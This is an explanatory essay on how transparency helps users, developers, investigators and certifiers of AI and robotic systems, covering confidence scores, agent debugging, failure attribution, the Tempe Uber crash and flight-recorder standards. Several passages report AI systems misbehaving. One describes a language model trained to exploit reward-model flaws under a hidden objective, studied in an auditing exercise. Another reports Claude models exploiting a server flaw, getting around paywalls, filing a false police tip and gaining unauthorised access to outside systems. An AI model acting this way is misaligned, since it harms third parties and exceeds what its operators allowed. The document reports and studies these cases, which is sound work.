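### Track records and confidence scores

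Telling people how reliable a system is may be a simpler way to calibrate their trust than explaining how it decides. Theodorou and colleagues describe a 2003 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which participants received extra feedback about a system's failures and learned when they could rely on it. Theodorou and colleagues also cite a recommendation that anyone overseeing a military robot should always be able to see how reliable it is in its current situation.

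A track record shows how often a system has been right. A confidence score is the system's estimate of how likely a particular output is to be right. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the outputs are correct, so that, for example, 90% of the outputs with a score of 90% are correct. A confidence score can help users in a way that average accuracy cannot, because it varies from case to case.

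Suppose the program that is right in 80 out of 100 cases marks 60 recommendations as high confidence, of which 57 are right, and 40 as low confidence, of which 23 are right. A user who knows only the average can follow every recommendation and make 80 correct decisions. A user who sees the marks can follow the 60 high-confidence recommendations and decide the other 40 cases alone. If they are right about 70% of those 40, they will make 57 + 28 = 85 correct decisions, more than the 82 in the example with an explanation, without learning anything about how the program works. This method depends on the user doing better than the program on the low-confidence cases. If they were right about only half of them, the total would fall to 77.

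Showing users an AI's confidence has helped in some studies but not in others. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a medical study in which doctors made more accurate diagnoses when the AI showed its confidence, and another study in which information about uncertainty reduced over-reliance. Cau and Spano found that people relied more on an AI, and found the task less demanding, when its confidence was high. This greater reliance is dangerous if the confidence score is inaccurate. Cau and Spano also cite an earlier study in which people adjusted their trust to the AI's confidence without making more accurate decisions. Raees and Papangelis list showing the AI's uncertainty among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance.

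Published accuracy figures can also lead people to follow a good system more often without helping them find its errors. Cau and Spano report that in several experiments people followed an AI more when they believed it was highly accurate. In one of them, the effect also depended on how accurate the AI seemed during use. One study of loan decisions found no such effect.

An accuracy figure can also go out of date. The AI in Johnson's experiment correctly diagnosed 90% of test images that resembled its training data, but only 69% when Johnson varied the position of the creatures more widely. A user who had seen only the first figure would have trusted the AI too much, and a confidence score based on the same data might also have been misleading.

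Knowing something about how a system works can help users recognize when not to trust it. A nurse who knows that a rehabilitation robot counts repetitions through its camera can expect it to miscount in a dark room, even if it has never made that mistake before.

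## How does transparency help developers find and fix faults?

If a rehabilitation robot miscounts exercises in a dark room, a nurse can switch on the light, but the robot's developers have to find out why it miscounts and fix the fault. In *Debugging is explaining*, Hindriks (2012) points out that programmers usually notice a defect because a program behaves unexpectedly, and that they have to explain that behavior to locate the defect.

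### Five steps of debugging

Suppose that the robot counted six repetitions when the patient did ten.

| Step | What the developers do | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce | Make the robot count six again | The camera images, the software version and settings, and any random numbers that affected the run |
| Locate | Find the first place where a right result turned into a wrong one | Intermediate results, such as where the software placed the patient's arms in each image |
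| Identify the cause | Find out why that part went wrong | A way to change one suspected factor, such as brightness, and nothing else |
| Repair | Change the faulty part | A rule, setting or set of training data whose effect they can predict |
| Check for new faults | Confirm that the robot counts ten and still does everything else | Earlier test cases, and knowledge of what else depends on the changed part |

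Developers can skip some of these steps. For instance, they could replace the whole counting program without learning what was wrong with the old one. That may be sensible for a cheap part, but the new program might have the same weakness, and they would not know to test it in the dark.

### Making the failure happen again

Restarting a robot's program is often not enough to reproduce a failure. As *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs* points out, a second run of a real-time program will often not show the same bug. The sensors may deliver slightly different readings, or the patient may move at another moment. The remedy it proposes is to store the original run so that the programmer can step backwards through it. (Accident recorders meet the same need for machines in everyday use.)

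Some failures depend on conditions that engineers cannot recreate, such as the weather when an AI system adjusted a building's heating, ventilation or lighting. In *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation*, Zech, Hammes and colleagues (2026) recommend that engineers replay and inspect such decisions in a digital twin, a simulation of the building updated with live sensor data. They have not yet measured how much this helps, and they warn that real buildings never behave exactly like their models.

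Developers can save a software agent's whole state, which seems to make its faults easier to trace, but they can easily leave something out. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved snapshots of a test environment in which an agent's tools fail at random. They ran five copies from each snapshot and compared them with the original run. When the tools failed 20% of the time, the five copies agreed with one another in all 24 test cases but differed from the original in 20 of them. This happened because a computer's "random" numbers come from a fixed sequence, and the copies restarted that sequence while the original run was already partway through it. Once the researchers also saved the position in the sequence, every copy matched the original.

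A developer who compared the copies only with one another would have thought the reproduction was exact. In this test the differences never changed the final score, and a fixed script made the decisions instead of a language model, so it is unclear how often such differences would mislead developers in practice. Exact reproduction may be impossible with a model that runs on another company's servers. In that case, developers have to repeat the run several times, with and without the suspected cause, and compare how often the failure occurs.

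### Debugging a robot whose plans can be read

The next two steps, locating the fault and identifying its cause, are much easier with robots that follow handwritten plans. Theodorou and colleagues designed ABOD3, the live display that helped visitors understand a small robot, mainly for developers. With its predecessor, a developer had to save the plan, load it into the program that runs it, test it (usually by reading log files) and then return to the editor to correct it. A complex robot could take many rounds of this.

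In ABOD3, the developer can watch a plan run and correct it in the same program. Each part of the plan flashes when the robot's software calls it, glows more brightly the more often it is called, and slowly dims when the calls stop. The developer can hide irrelevant parts, which matters because such a robot may make thousands of calls per minute. The tool can also play a video of the robot next to a recorded log. If the robot backs away from an empty corner, for example, the developer can see which part of the plan lit up at that moment and which sensor reading triggered it.

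Theodorou and colleagues report that the tool was useful for debugging their own robot, but they did not measure whether it saved time or helped developers find more faults. They acknowledge that their beliefs about transparency still need testing.

A display still leaves the developer to work out why a condition was true, and the reason may lie much earlier in the run. Winikoff (2017), in *Debugging Agent Programs with “Why?” Questions*, lets the programmer ask the program directly. In Winikoff's example, a simulated agent searches four rooms for coloured blocks and has to deliver a red, a yellow and a blue one, in that order. It has an ordered list of plans and uses the first one whose condition is true:

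| Order | Condition | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are no colours left to deliver | Stop |
| 2 | The agent knows of a block of the next colour and is not holding that block | Go to the block and pick it up |
| 3 | The agent is holding a block of the next colour | Take it to the drop zone and put it down |
| 4 | The agent is holding a block of another colour | Put it down |
| 5 | There is a room the agent has not visited | Go there |

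The agent delivers the red and yellow blocks correctly. It then picks up a blue block, walks to a second blue block and tries to pick that up too, but can't because it can hold only one. After this detour, it delivers the first blue block and finishes.

Like the "Why did you do that?" button, the system works back through the trace, but it looks for earlier points where the program could have done something else. Its answer therefore includes the goal and the plan's condition, and also that every earlier plan in the list was inapplicable or had failed and every earlier step in the plan had succeeded. The programmer can ask "why?" again about any of these. In the example, the programmer begins with the failed attempt to pick up a second block. The system answers that plan 2 applied because the second block was blue, blue was the next colour, and the agent was not holding *that* block.

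The programmer expected the agent to go to the drop zone instead and asks why it did not. To answer such questions, the system checks whether the plan containing the expected step was inapplicable, failed before reaching that step, or was never tried because an earlier plan succeeded. Here the answer is that the agent did go to the drop zone, but later. The right plan therefore exists, so either the order of the plans or the condition of plan 2 must be wrong.

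Next, the programmer asks why the condition of plan 2 was true. It became true when the agent put down the yellow block, since blue was then the next colour. One part of the condition, that the agent was not holding the second blue block, was already true. When the programmer asks about this part, the system reports that it had been true since the start of the run. This looks odd because the agent had picked up several blocks since then, and the programmer realises that the condition checks for one particular block when it should check for any block.

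Every answer in this exchange was true, but none identified the fault. The programmer found it by comparing the answers with what the agent should do, which the trace does not contain. The system spared the programmer from going back through the run by hand to find when each part of the condition became true, as an ordinary debugging tool would have required.

Winikoff had not yet tested the method with programmers. The evidence that such questions speed up debugging comes from an earlier tool for ordinary software, Ko and Myers' Whyline. Winikoff reports that Whyline cut debugging time by a factor of eight for programmers using the Alice language, and that novices with the tool debugged Java programs about twice as fast as more experienced programmers without it. Winikoff expects agent programs to benefit as well, because cause and effect can be so far apart in them.

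### The horse and the photographer's tag

A learned system has no wrong condition in its code for a programmer to find, but its failures can sometimes be diagnosed, as a well-known case from image recognition shows. Zech and colleagues are too pessimistic when they say there is no way to diagnose why a learned controller fails.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined a program trained to name the objects in photographs. It used an older technique than deep learning but recognised horses about as well as a deep network did. The researchers used a feature-attribution method, which passes the program's score back through the calculation and divides it among the pixels. For many horse pictures, the resulting heat map highlighted a source credit in the corner instead of the horse. About a fifth of the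 horse pictures had this line of text.

A heat map alone would have been weak evidence, given how often such maps have misled people. But the researchers also changed the supposed cause. When they removed the tag from a picture of a horse, the program no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a car, the program labelled the car a horse. (Clever Hans was a real horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the body language of the people around it.)

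Ordinary testing had not exposed the fault because the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs and had the same tags. The program was relying on those tags to get the right answer, which would not work on photographs from elsewhere.

Looking at heat maps one at a time is slow, and a person might dismiss a strange one as an accident. Lapuschkin and colleagues had a computer sort the maps for all the horse pictures into groups with similar patterns. It found four groups: pictures in which the program relied on a horse and rider, upright pictures with the tag, wide pictures with the tag, and pictures in which the program relied on hurdles and other riding equipment. A developer who had never thought about tags could notice the two tag groups and investigate.

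### Faults that the developer does not suspect

The horse case suggests that explanations can reveal faults nobody was looking for. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues tested this idea by planting faults. The explanations could show that a model relied on the background of a picture instead of the object, but they did not reliably identify training examples with the wrong label. People asked to judge whether a model was defective relied mainly on its predictions and made little use of the explanations.

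A second set of experiments, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), comes closer to a developer's real situation. The researchers trained image models to rely on a planted signal, such as a text tag, a stripe or a blurred background, then tested whether someone unaware of the signal could discover it from explanations of ordinary pictures. The explanations included heat maps, measures of how much a model relies on a named concept, and lists of the training examples that most influenced a decision.

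None of these methods worked well when the signal was unknown, and the blur was especially hard to detect. A heat map shows which part of a picture mattered, but a blur has no outline, so the map might highlight only the background. A concept-based method requires the developer to name the concept to test, and a developer who doesn't already suspect blur won't name it.

The heat maps also sometimes indicated that a model relied on a planted signal when it did not. A developer who trusted them could spend days trying to fix a fault that did not exist.

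These results are consistent with the horse case, where the tag was readable, always in a corner, and made no sense as evidence of a horse. An explanation seems most useful for debugging when people can recognise the fault at a glance. It can also help a developer test a suspicion, because someone who already suspects tags knows what to look for and which edit to try.

Even then, developers have to read the explanation correctly. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using two popular tools on a dataset with common problems, such as missing values. One tool was a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. The other was a post-hoc method that scores each feature's contribution. They then surveyed 197 more data scientists. People over-trusted and misused both tools, and few could accurately describe what the charts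 showed. Even the readable model, which displays its workings faithfully, did not ensure that professionals noticed what was wrong with it.

### Four teams look for a hidden objective

Large language models can have faults that show up only in certain conversations. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with such a fault and had four teams search for it.

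The fault concerned reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers gave the model fictional documents describing flaws in these programs, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of the flaws. Afterwards it also exploited flaws it had only read about, which suggested that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever the programs would reward.

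The four teams knew neither the objective nor how the researchers had trained the model. Three of them had the model's weights and training data, and all three uncovered the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing answers, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal signals down into features that people can often interpret.

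The three teams that succeeded had access to both the weights and the data, so the exercise does not show which kind of access mattered more. Only one team had less access, and it may have been unlucky. The researchers had also planted the fault by training the model on documents that described it, which anyone with the training data could find. If a model acquired a bad objective by accident, its training data might contain no such documents.

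Still, the result is more encouraging than those from the tests with planted image signals, because the teams found something they could not have named in advance. They could follow up anything strange and check one kind of evidence against another, whereas the image tests measured what each explanation method could show by itself.

### Which agent made the mistake, and at which step?

A software agent can make a mistake, carry on to the end and deliver a wrong result, whereas a traditional program usually reports an error where it fails. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), the effects of an early bad decision may become visible only many steps later. The fault is harder to trace when several agents divide up a task, with one planning, another searching the web and a third writing code. Developers then have to find both the agent and the step responsible, which is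 called failure attribution.

Reading long logs is slow, so many researchers have tried using language models to do it. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains 184 failed runs in which human experts marked the agent and the step responsible for the failure. That step is the earliest one at which a correct action would have led to success. When the benchmark appeared, the best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

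Newer models do better, although identifying the right step remains difficult. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on logs from the same benchmark. On short logs, with about 9 steps, the best scores were 67% for the agent and 52% for the step. On long logs, with about 29 steps, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent 82% of the time but the right step only 36% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best step score, 39%. The percentages suggest that the test included only 28 long logs, so the two models' step scores differ by a single log. The agent is much easier to name than the step because one agent may act a dozen times in a run.

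Zheng and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to identify the faulty step from the internal signals of smaller models. For one model, Qwen 7B, the classifier was right in 48% of the short logs, compared with only 14% for the best method of prompting the model. They conclude that the models contain information about the fault that does not appear in their answers. But the classifier was trained on labelled examples, which the model was not given, and this may explain some of the gap.

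The clearest evidence that transparency helps developers locate faults comes from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The study collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and varied how much of each run a language model could see when looking for the fault. A full trace included each agent's inputs and outputs, along with a description of the system.

| Information available | Right agent | Right step |
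|---|---|---|
| Only what each agent produced | 54% | 17% |
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Full trace, and the ability to re-run the system | 67% | 33% |

The full trace nearly doubled the share of faulty steps that the method located. This makes sense because an agent's output alone often does not show whether a wrong answer came from the agent's own mistake or from wrong information it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the runs in Who&When, which recorded only outputs, a developer could not reliably find the fault. Their method was also told the correct answer to each task. Without that answer, the share of faulty steps it located fell to 26% with the full trace and 28% with re-running.

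More information does not help if the important part gets lost in it. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes DuoTrace, a tool that narrows a log down to likely steps and their context before a model looks for the fault. It improved all six methods in the study, and the best combination reached 72.3% accuracy in identifying the agent responsible and 50.0% in identifying the faulty step.

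### Do failures have a single cause?

These scores assume that each failure has one right answer. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked 29 runs from Who&When and found the official label doubtful in 14. In one run, the agents tried four approaches to the same task, and each failed for a different reason. Elsewhere in that run, the agent in charge told the web agent to click a button that did not exist, and the web agent clicked something unrelated without reporting the problem. Blaming only one of the two would be arbitrary. GPT-5 named the official step 53% of the time on runs with clear labels and 7% of the time on runs with doubtful ones.

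*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which three experts independently marked every faulty step in 289 runs. The experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might think, for instance, that an agent should have searched the web first, while another might find it reasonable to start by writing code. When the researchers asked language models the same question several times, the answers matched the views of different experts well. The paper concludes that the models' low scores elsewhere mostly reflect benchmark design rather than a lack of ability.

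That conclusion seems partly right. A developer can use a list of three plausible faults, and a model that identifies the second-best one has not failed completely. But experts may disagree about a log because they cannot tell from it what caused the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that reading a finished log is not enough to distinguish a cause from something that happened alongside it. To show that an early mistake caused the failure, a developer has to go back to that point, correct the mistake and let the agent continue.

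Researchers can also avoid the problem by creating failures themselves. *Who&When Pro*, a much larger benchmark from 2026, replays the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inserts a known error. This method has produced 12,326 failures whose origin is certain. Errors that agents make on their own may be subtler, though.

### A known cause may still have no repair

Ma and colleagues built DoVer to test a suspected cause of a failure by trying to repair it. The system splits a failed run into separate attempts, and a language model suggests which step in each attempt was faulty. DoVer then edits the plan or instruction at that step, keeps everything before it, and lets the agents continue from there. It tries each edit three times.

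On general research tasks, 18% of the re-runs succeeded on two sets of harder problems and 28% on an easier set. On school mathematics, 49% succeeded. By contrast, asking the model to criticise its final answer and try again fixed none of 26 failed research tasks. Sometimes several different edits could each repair the same failure, so a successful repair does not prove that the developer has found the only cause.

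A failed repair can also show that a diagnosis was wrong. In one run, the model had attributed the failure to the web agent not finding a data file. The agent opened the file when given an edited instruction to do so, but the task still failed. It had already opened that file in the original run, so the failure had another cause.

On the harder tasks, the test neither confirmed nor refuted about 60% of the suspected causes, often because the agents did not carry out the edited instruction. After one edit, the web agent was supposed to jump to the bottom of a page, where it would find a link to a scientific paper, but it had no tool for this and scrolled down one screen instead. A better instruction could not have solved the problem. After Ma and colleagues added a scrolling tool and improved the way the agent read PDF files, three of these unresolved tasks succeeded.

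Diagnosis and repair can therefore require different kinds of access. Someone reading the log could suggest what the web agent should have done, but only someone able to change its software could make it do so. Correcting a single run also leaves the system unchanged, so if the agent in charge tends to give vague instructions, it will keep doing so unless the developers change its general instructions or retrain the model.

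Retraining is also the hardest repair to check for new faults. The programmer in Winikoff's example can correct one condition and read the other four plans to see whether they still fit. A developer who deletes the tags from the horse photographs and retrains the program may change every weight in it. The tag will no longer matter, but the program also relied on hurdles and may now rely on them more. To check, the developer would have to produce and sort the heat maps again, then test the program on photographs of horses in fields without hurdles.

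## What must be recorded so that a failure can be explained afterwards?

Investigators cannot repeat a road accident the way a developer can rerun an image classifier on the same photographs to check whether it relies on a tag. To simulate the accident, they need the original speeds, positions and sensor readings, which exist only if a machine saved them at the time. Witnesses can fill some of the gaps, but they may misremember, and none of them saw what happened inside the software. In their paper on the IEEE standard, Winfield and colleagues therefore call something like an aircraft's flight recorder essential for autonomous systems.

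### The ethical black box

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed such a recorder in 2017. They called it an ethical black box because they thought it irresponsible to put robots to work among people without one. In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a first draft of an open standard for robots that interact with people.

Larger aircraft began to carry flight recorders in 1958, and modern ones store more than 1,000 parameters, including how the pilots moved the controls and the autopilot's settings, but not the pilots' reasons. The ethical black box would store a robot's sensor readings, the commands to its motors, what the motors actually did, its decisions and, ideally, the reasons for them.

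Data would flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder could not affect the robot's behaviour. The researchers also hope the recorder will help robots answer "Why did you just do that?", but they admit in a footnote that a robot that consulted its own recorder would break this rule.

In one of the draft's examples, a small wheeled robot turns left. The recorder's entry contains the date and time, the angles of both wheels, the readings of eight infrared sensors and the reason "obstacle detected". Two neighbouring sensors read higher than the other six, so an investigator can check the reason against the data. With a neural network, the reason might come from a separate program, and the recorder would then preserve a post-hoc explanation as if it were part of the decision.

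The draft standard makes almost every field for the robot's operation optional, including decisions and the reasons for them. IEEE 7001 likewise requires these for investigators only at level 4. Manufacturers choose their own numerical codes for decisions, so an investigator would need the manufacturer's list to read them. This flexibility lets very different robots use the same format, but a recorder could meet the draft standard while storing little more than the time.

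The suggested default is to record data from motors and short-range sensors every two seconds, camera images every ten seconds, and users' commands whenever they occur. That may be enough for a slow robot in a care home, but a car at 45 miles per hour travels 40 metres in two seconds, so it would probably need more frequent recording.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and one employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that looks for the causes of accidents and does not assign legal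 blame. Its investigators used the system's log to reconstruct the last seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of the woman | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects her |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
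| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |

The software predicted where an object would go partly from its earlier positions. But it discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's classification, so it repeatedly treated the woman as something that had just appeared. It predicted that unknown objects would stay still and that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would travel along it. As a result, it did not identify that she was walking across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

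The log also shows why braking was delayed. Uber feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so it programmed the software to wait one second after detecting an emergency. During that second the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the software did not warn her. By then the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

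The same figures show that the car could probably have stopped without treating the situation as an emergency if the software had predicted the woman's path correctly at any time in the first three seconds after detecting her. Uber limited the car's deceleration to 7 m/s² and allowed it to increase by at most 5 m/s² per second. Within these limits, a car travelling at 44.6 miles per hour (about 20 metres per second) needs roughly 42 metres to stop. The logged speeds imply that the car was still about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before hitting her.

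Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only reduce the force of a collision. The NTSB nevertheless named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. The investigators could use the log to explain the software's decisions, but they also had to ask why Uber had relied so heavily on one person to catch the software's mistakes.

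### What the cameras missed

The woman becomes visible in the video from the forward-facing cameras only about two seconds before impact, but the radar had detected her 3.6 seconds before that. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could also see considerably better than the video suggested. Someone with only the video might wrongly conclude that she had stepped out of the dark too late for any driver or machine to react. The video also doesn't show the changing classifications or the one-second wait, so a viewer might have blamed the sensors or the brakes.

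The driving log could not show where the operator was looking, but an inward-facing camera showed that she looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up again about one second before it. She told investigators that she had put her personal phone in her purse and had been attending to the driving system's tablet just before the crash. The video shows her placing a phone in the centre console before the trip, and phone records show that she was streaming a television programme. The tablet's log shows that she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes.

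Volvo also used the records to simulate the crash with its own emergency braking system active, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Across 20 variations of the woman's movements, the system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. These figures are probably optimistic, because Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and had an interest in the result.

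### What vehicle recorders have to store

The Volvo's standard modules saved between 8 and 15 seconds of data around the impact. Their data on the car's movements matched Uber's. But the module that logs Volvo's driver assistance systems contained nothing about them, because they were off. Investigators with only the standard modules would have known how fast the car was going, but not why it failed to stop.

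International rules for automated cars fill only part of this gap. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, requires a dedicated recorder for automated driving. It must log events such as when the driver switches the system on or off, when the system asks the driver to take over, and when an emergency manoeuvre or collision occurs. Each entry includes the time and, in some cases, a reason, such as the driver taking the wheel. UN Regulation No. 160 separately covers event data recorders, which store speed, braking and similar data from the seconds around a crash.

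These rules mainly help establish whether the person or the software was driving. At Tempe, such recorders would have shown that the software was in control until the last moment and that the car had barely slowed down. The rules would not have required them to store how the software classified the woman or where it expected her to go, the information that revealed the fault. To explain decisions, a rule would have to require at least the detected objects, their predicted paths and the chosen plan, recorded as often as the software updates them. A car controlled by a single neural network may produce no list of objects, so regulators would have to settle for the sensor data and the exact software version, which would let engineers rerun the network on the same inputs.

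### Records that nobody read

Uber's inward-facing cameras recorded operators on every trip. On the night of the crash, the operator looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. Uber could have used such recordings to check whether its operators were watching the road, but the NTSB found that it rarely did. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that state officials told investigators they had not collected any information from self-driving companies to monitor safety.

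Developers of software agents have the same problem, even though agents leave far more records than cars do. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which its Claude models had acted improperly on real websites. For example, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

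One case is known in more detail because the police described it themselves. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in a form saying that it might have information about a case. The police did not know about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip, marked as spam, in the website's records, where it had been since July. Nobody had forwarded it to detectives, so it probably did no harm. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic itself took more than two months to discover what had happened.

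The number of records makes such delays easier to understand. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more serious cases, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three of these cases by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth case, which happened in January and was discovered only in August.

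Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would need more than 70 years of full-time work. The search found the four known cases again and no others as serious. This is some evidence that it worked, but four cases are too few to show how often it would miss one, and a Claude model may overlook the same things as the model it is checking. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep logs for some systems, but a company also needs a way to find the few entries that matter.

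### How long to keep the data, and who controls it

Late discovery also affects how much a recorder has to store. When the ethical black box is full, it overwrites its oldest entries. The example camera image in the draft standard takes up about 307,000 bytes, so storing one every ten seconds would use 2.65 gigabytes a day. A recorder with 64 gigabytes of memory would start losing its oldest images after about 24 days. If a robot did something unobtrusive, such as sending a false tip, and nobody noticed for 81 days, the images from that day would be gone.

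A slow robot could keep all its data for longer, but this would worsen the privacy problem. The draft has fields for camera images and sound, and a care robot could record patients undressing or visitors who never agreed to its presence. Charisi and colleagues had already treated privacy, and how much a robot should record and over what period, as unsolved problems. To meet the higher levels of IEEE 7001, developers must tell bystanders what data a system records, but this does not help somebody who cannot avoid the robot.

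One compromise is to delete images and sound after a few days unless somebody reports an incident, and to keep the written entries for much longer. In the draft's example, an entry without images is less than 1,000 bytes, so even one every two seconds would need less than 45 megabytes a day. But an investigator who reads "obstacle detected" three months later could no longer check the images to see whether there was an obstacle.

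The company that built the system usually holds the records, even though they may show that it was at fault. At Tempe, Uber supplied the driving log and a playback of the sensor data. Investigators could use the Volvo modules to check the car's speed and movements independently, but not how the software had classified the woman. There is no sign that Uber altered anything. Victims may find it harder than a federal agency to obtain such data, and US law bars them from using an NTSB report as evidence in a civil claim for damages.

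Outside access can make a company look more closely at its own records. While preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found the transcripts that its first search had missed. The draft standard for robots protects records less than the word "secure" in its definition of an ethical black box suggests. It specifies a non-cryptographic checksum, which can reveal accidental damage to an entry, but anyone who deliberately changed the entry could calculate a matching checksum. An investigator could detect the change by comparing the entry with a copy outside the company's control.

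## What does a certifier need to see before approving an autonomous system?

Unlike an accident investigator, who looks for the cause of a known failure, a certifier has to judge whether a system is safe enough before it enters service, usually without having helped to build it. Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, describe the certifier's job as arguing, with evidence, that the system will always behave as intended. They write that the intelligent, adaptive software is the hardest part of an autonomous system for a certifier to be sure of.

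Civil aviation shows the difficulty clearly, because it has strict procedures for ordinary software and its regulators have published detailed plans for AI.

### Verification and validation

In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reduces verification and validation to two questions: did we build the item to its specification, and did we build the right item?

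The crash in Tempe shows the difference between verification and validation. Uber's designers had not allowed for people who cross the road away from a crosswalk. Software that matched their design would have passed verification, but anyone who validated the design against how people really cross roads should have noticed the omission.

Machine learning engineers also use "validation" to mean comparing versions of a model on data set aside during training. A developer can therefore report good validation results without having validated the system in the certifier's sense.

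Both activities need a specification, and many tasks don't have one. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur et al., 2022) gives the example of the UK Highway Code, which tells drivers to move back to the left as soon as they can after overtaking but not to "cut in". Learner drivers find out what this means from an instructor. A program needs something more exact, such as a minimum distance, which the Code does not give. Doctors likewise have never fully written down what they look for in a scan.

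### How regulators approve ordinary aviation software

Developers of aircraft software usually follow a standard called DO-178C, which American and European regulators accept. It sorts software into levels, from A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, where a failure would not affect safety. Levels closer to A require more evidence.

Much of that evidence concerns traceability, the recorded links between each requirement, the code that carries it out and the tests that check it. A simplified example is a warning that the aircraft is about to land with its wheels up:

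| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| System requirement | Warn the crew if the aircraft is about to land with its wheels up |
| High-level software requirement | Sound a warning below 500 feet if the landing gear is not locked down |
| Low-level software requirement | Ten times a second, read the height and the gear sensor, and set the warning to "on" if the height is below 500 and the gear is not locked |
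| Code | A single "if" statement with two conditions |
| Tests | 499 feet, gear up: warning. 501 feet, gear up: no warning. 499 feet, gear down: no warning |

A reviewer can follow the links between requirements and code in either direction. If a requirement has no linked code, a function is missing. The developer has to justify or remove any code that has no linked requirement, because it may do something nobody asked for.

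The developer also measures how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. At level A, the developer must show that each condition can change the result by itself. The three tests above show this for height and landing gear. The first and second tests differ only in height, the first and third differ only in landing gear, and the result changes both times.

Programmers of critical software also follow strict coding rules. Lyons and colleagues mention the standards for the Joint Strike Fighter, a military aircraft, which forbid functions that call themselves and code that can never run. In their view, such restrictions rule out all but the simplest automation.

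### Where a neural network breaks the chain

Suppose a neural network guides a landing by finding the runway in camera images, as in a system EASA studied with the company Daedalean. The developer can still write a requirement, such as locating the runway's corners from three kilometres away in light haze. But no part of the network deals with haze, and no weight corresponds to a requirement. A reviewer could not say what any one of the network's millions of weights was for, or whether the aircraft would be safer without it.

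Code coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, does not help either. The code that runs a neural network mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so a single image may exercise nearly all of it. The developer could report almost complete coverage without knowing whether the network recognises a runway in snow.

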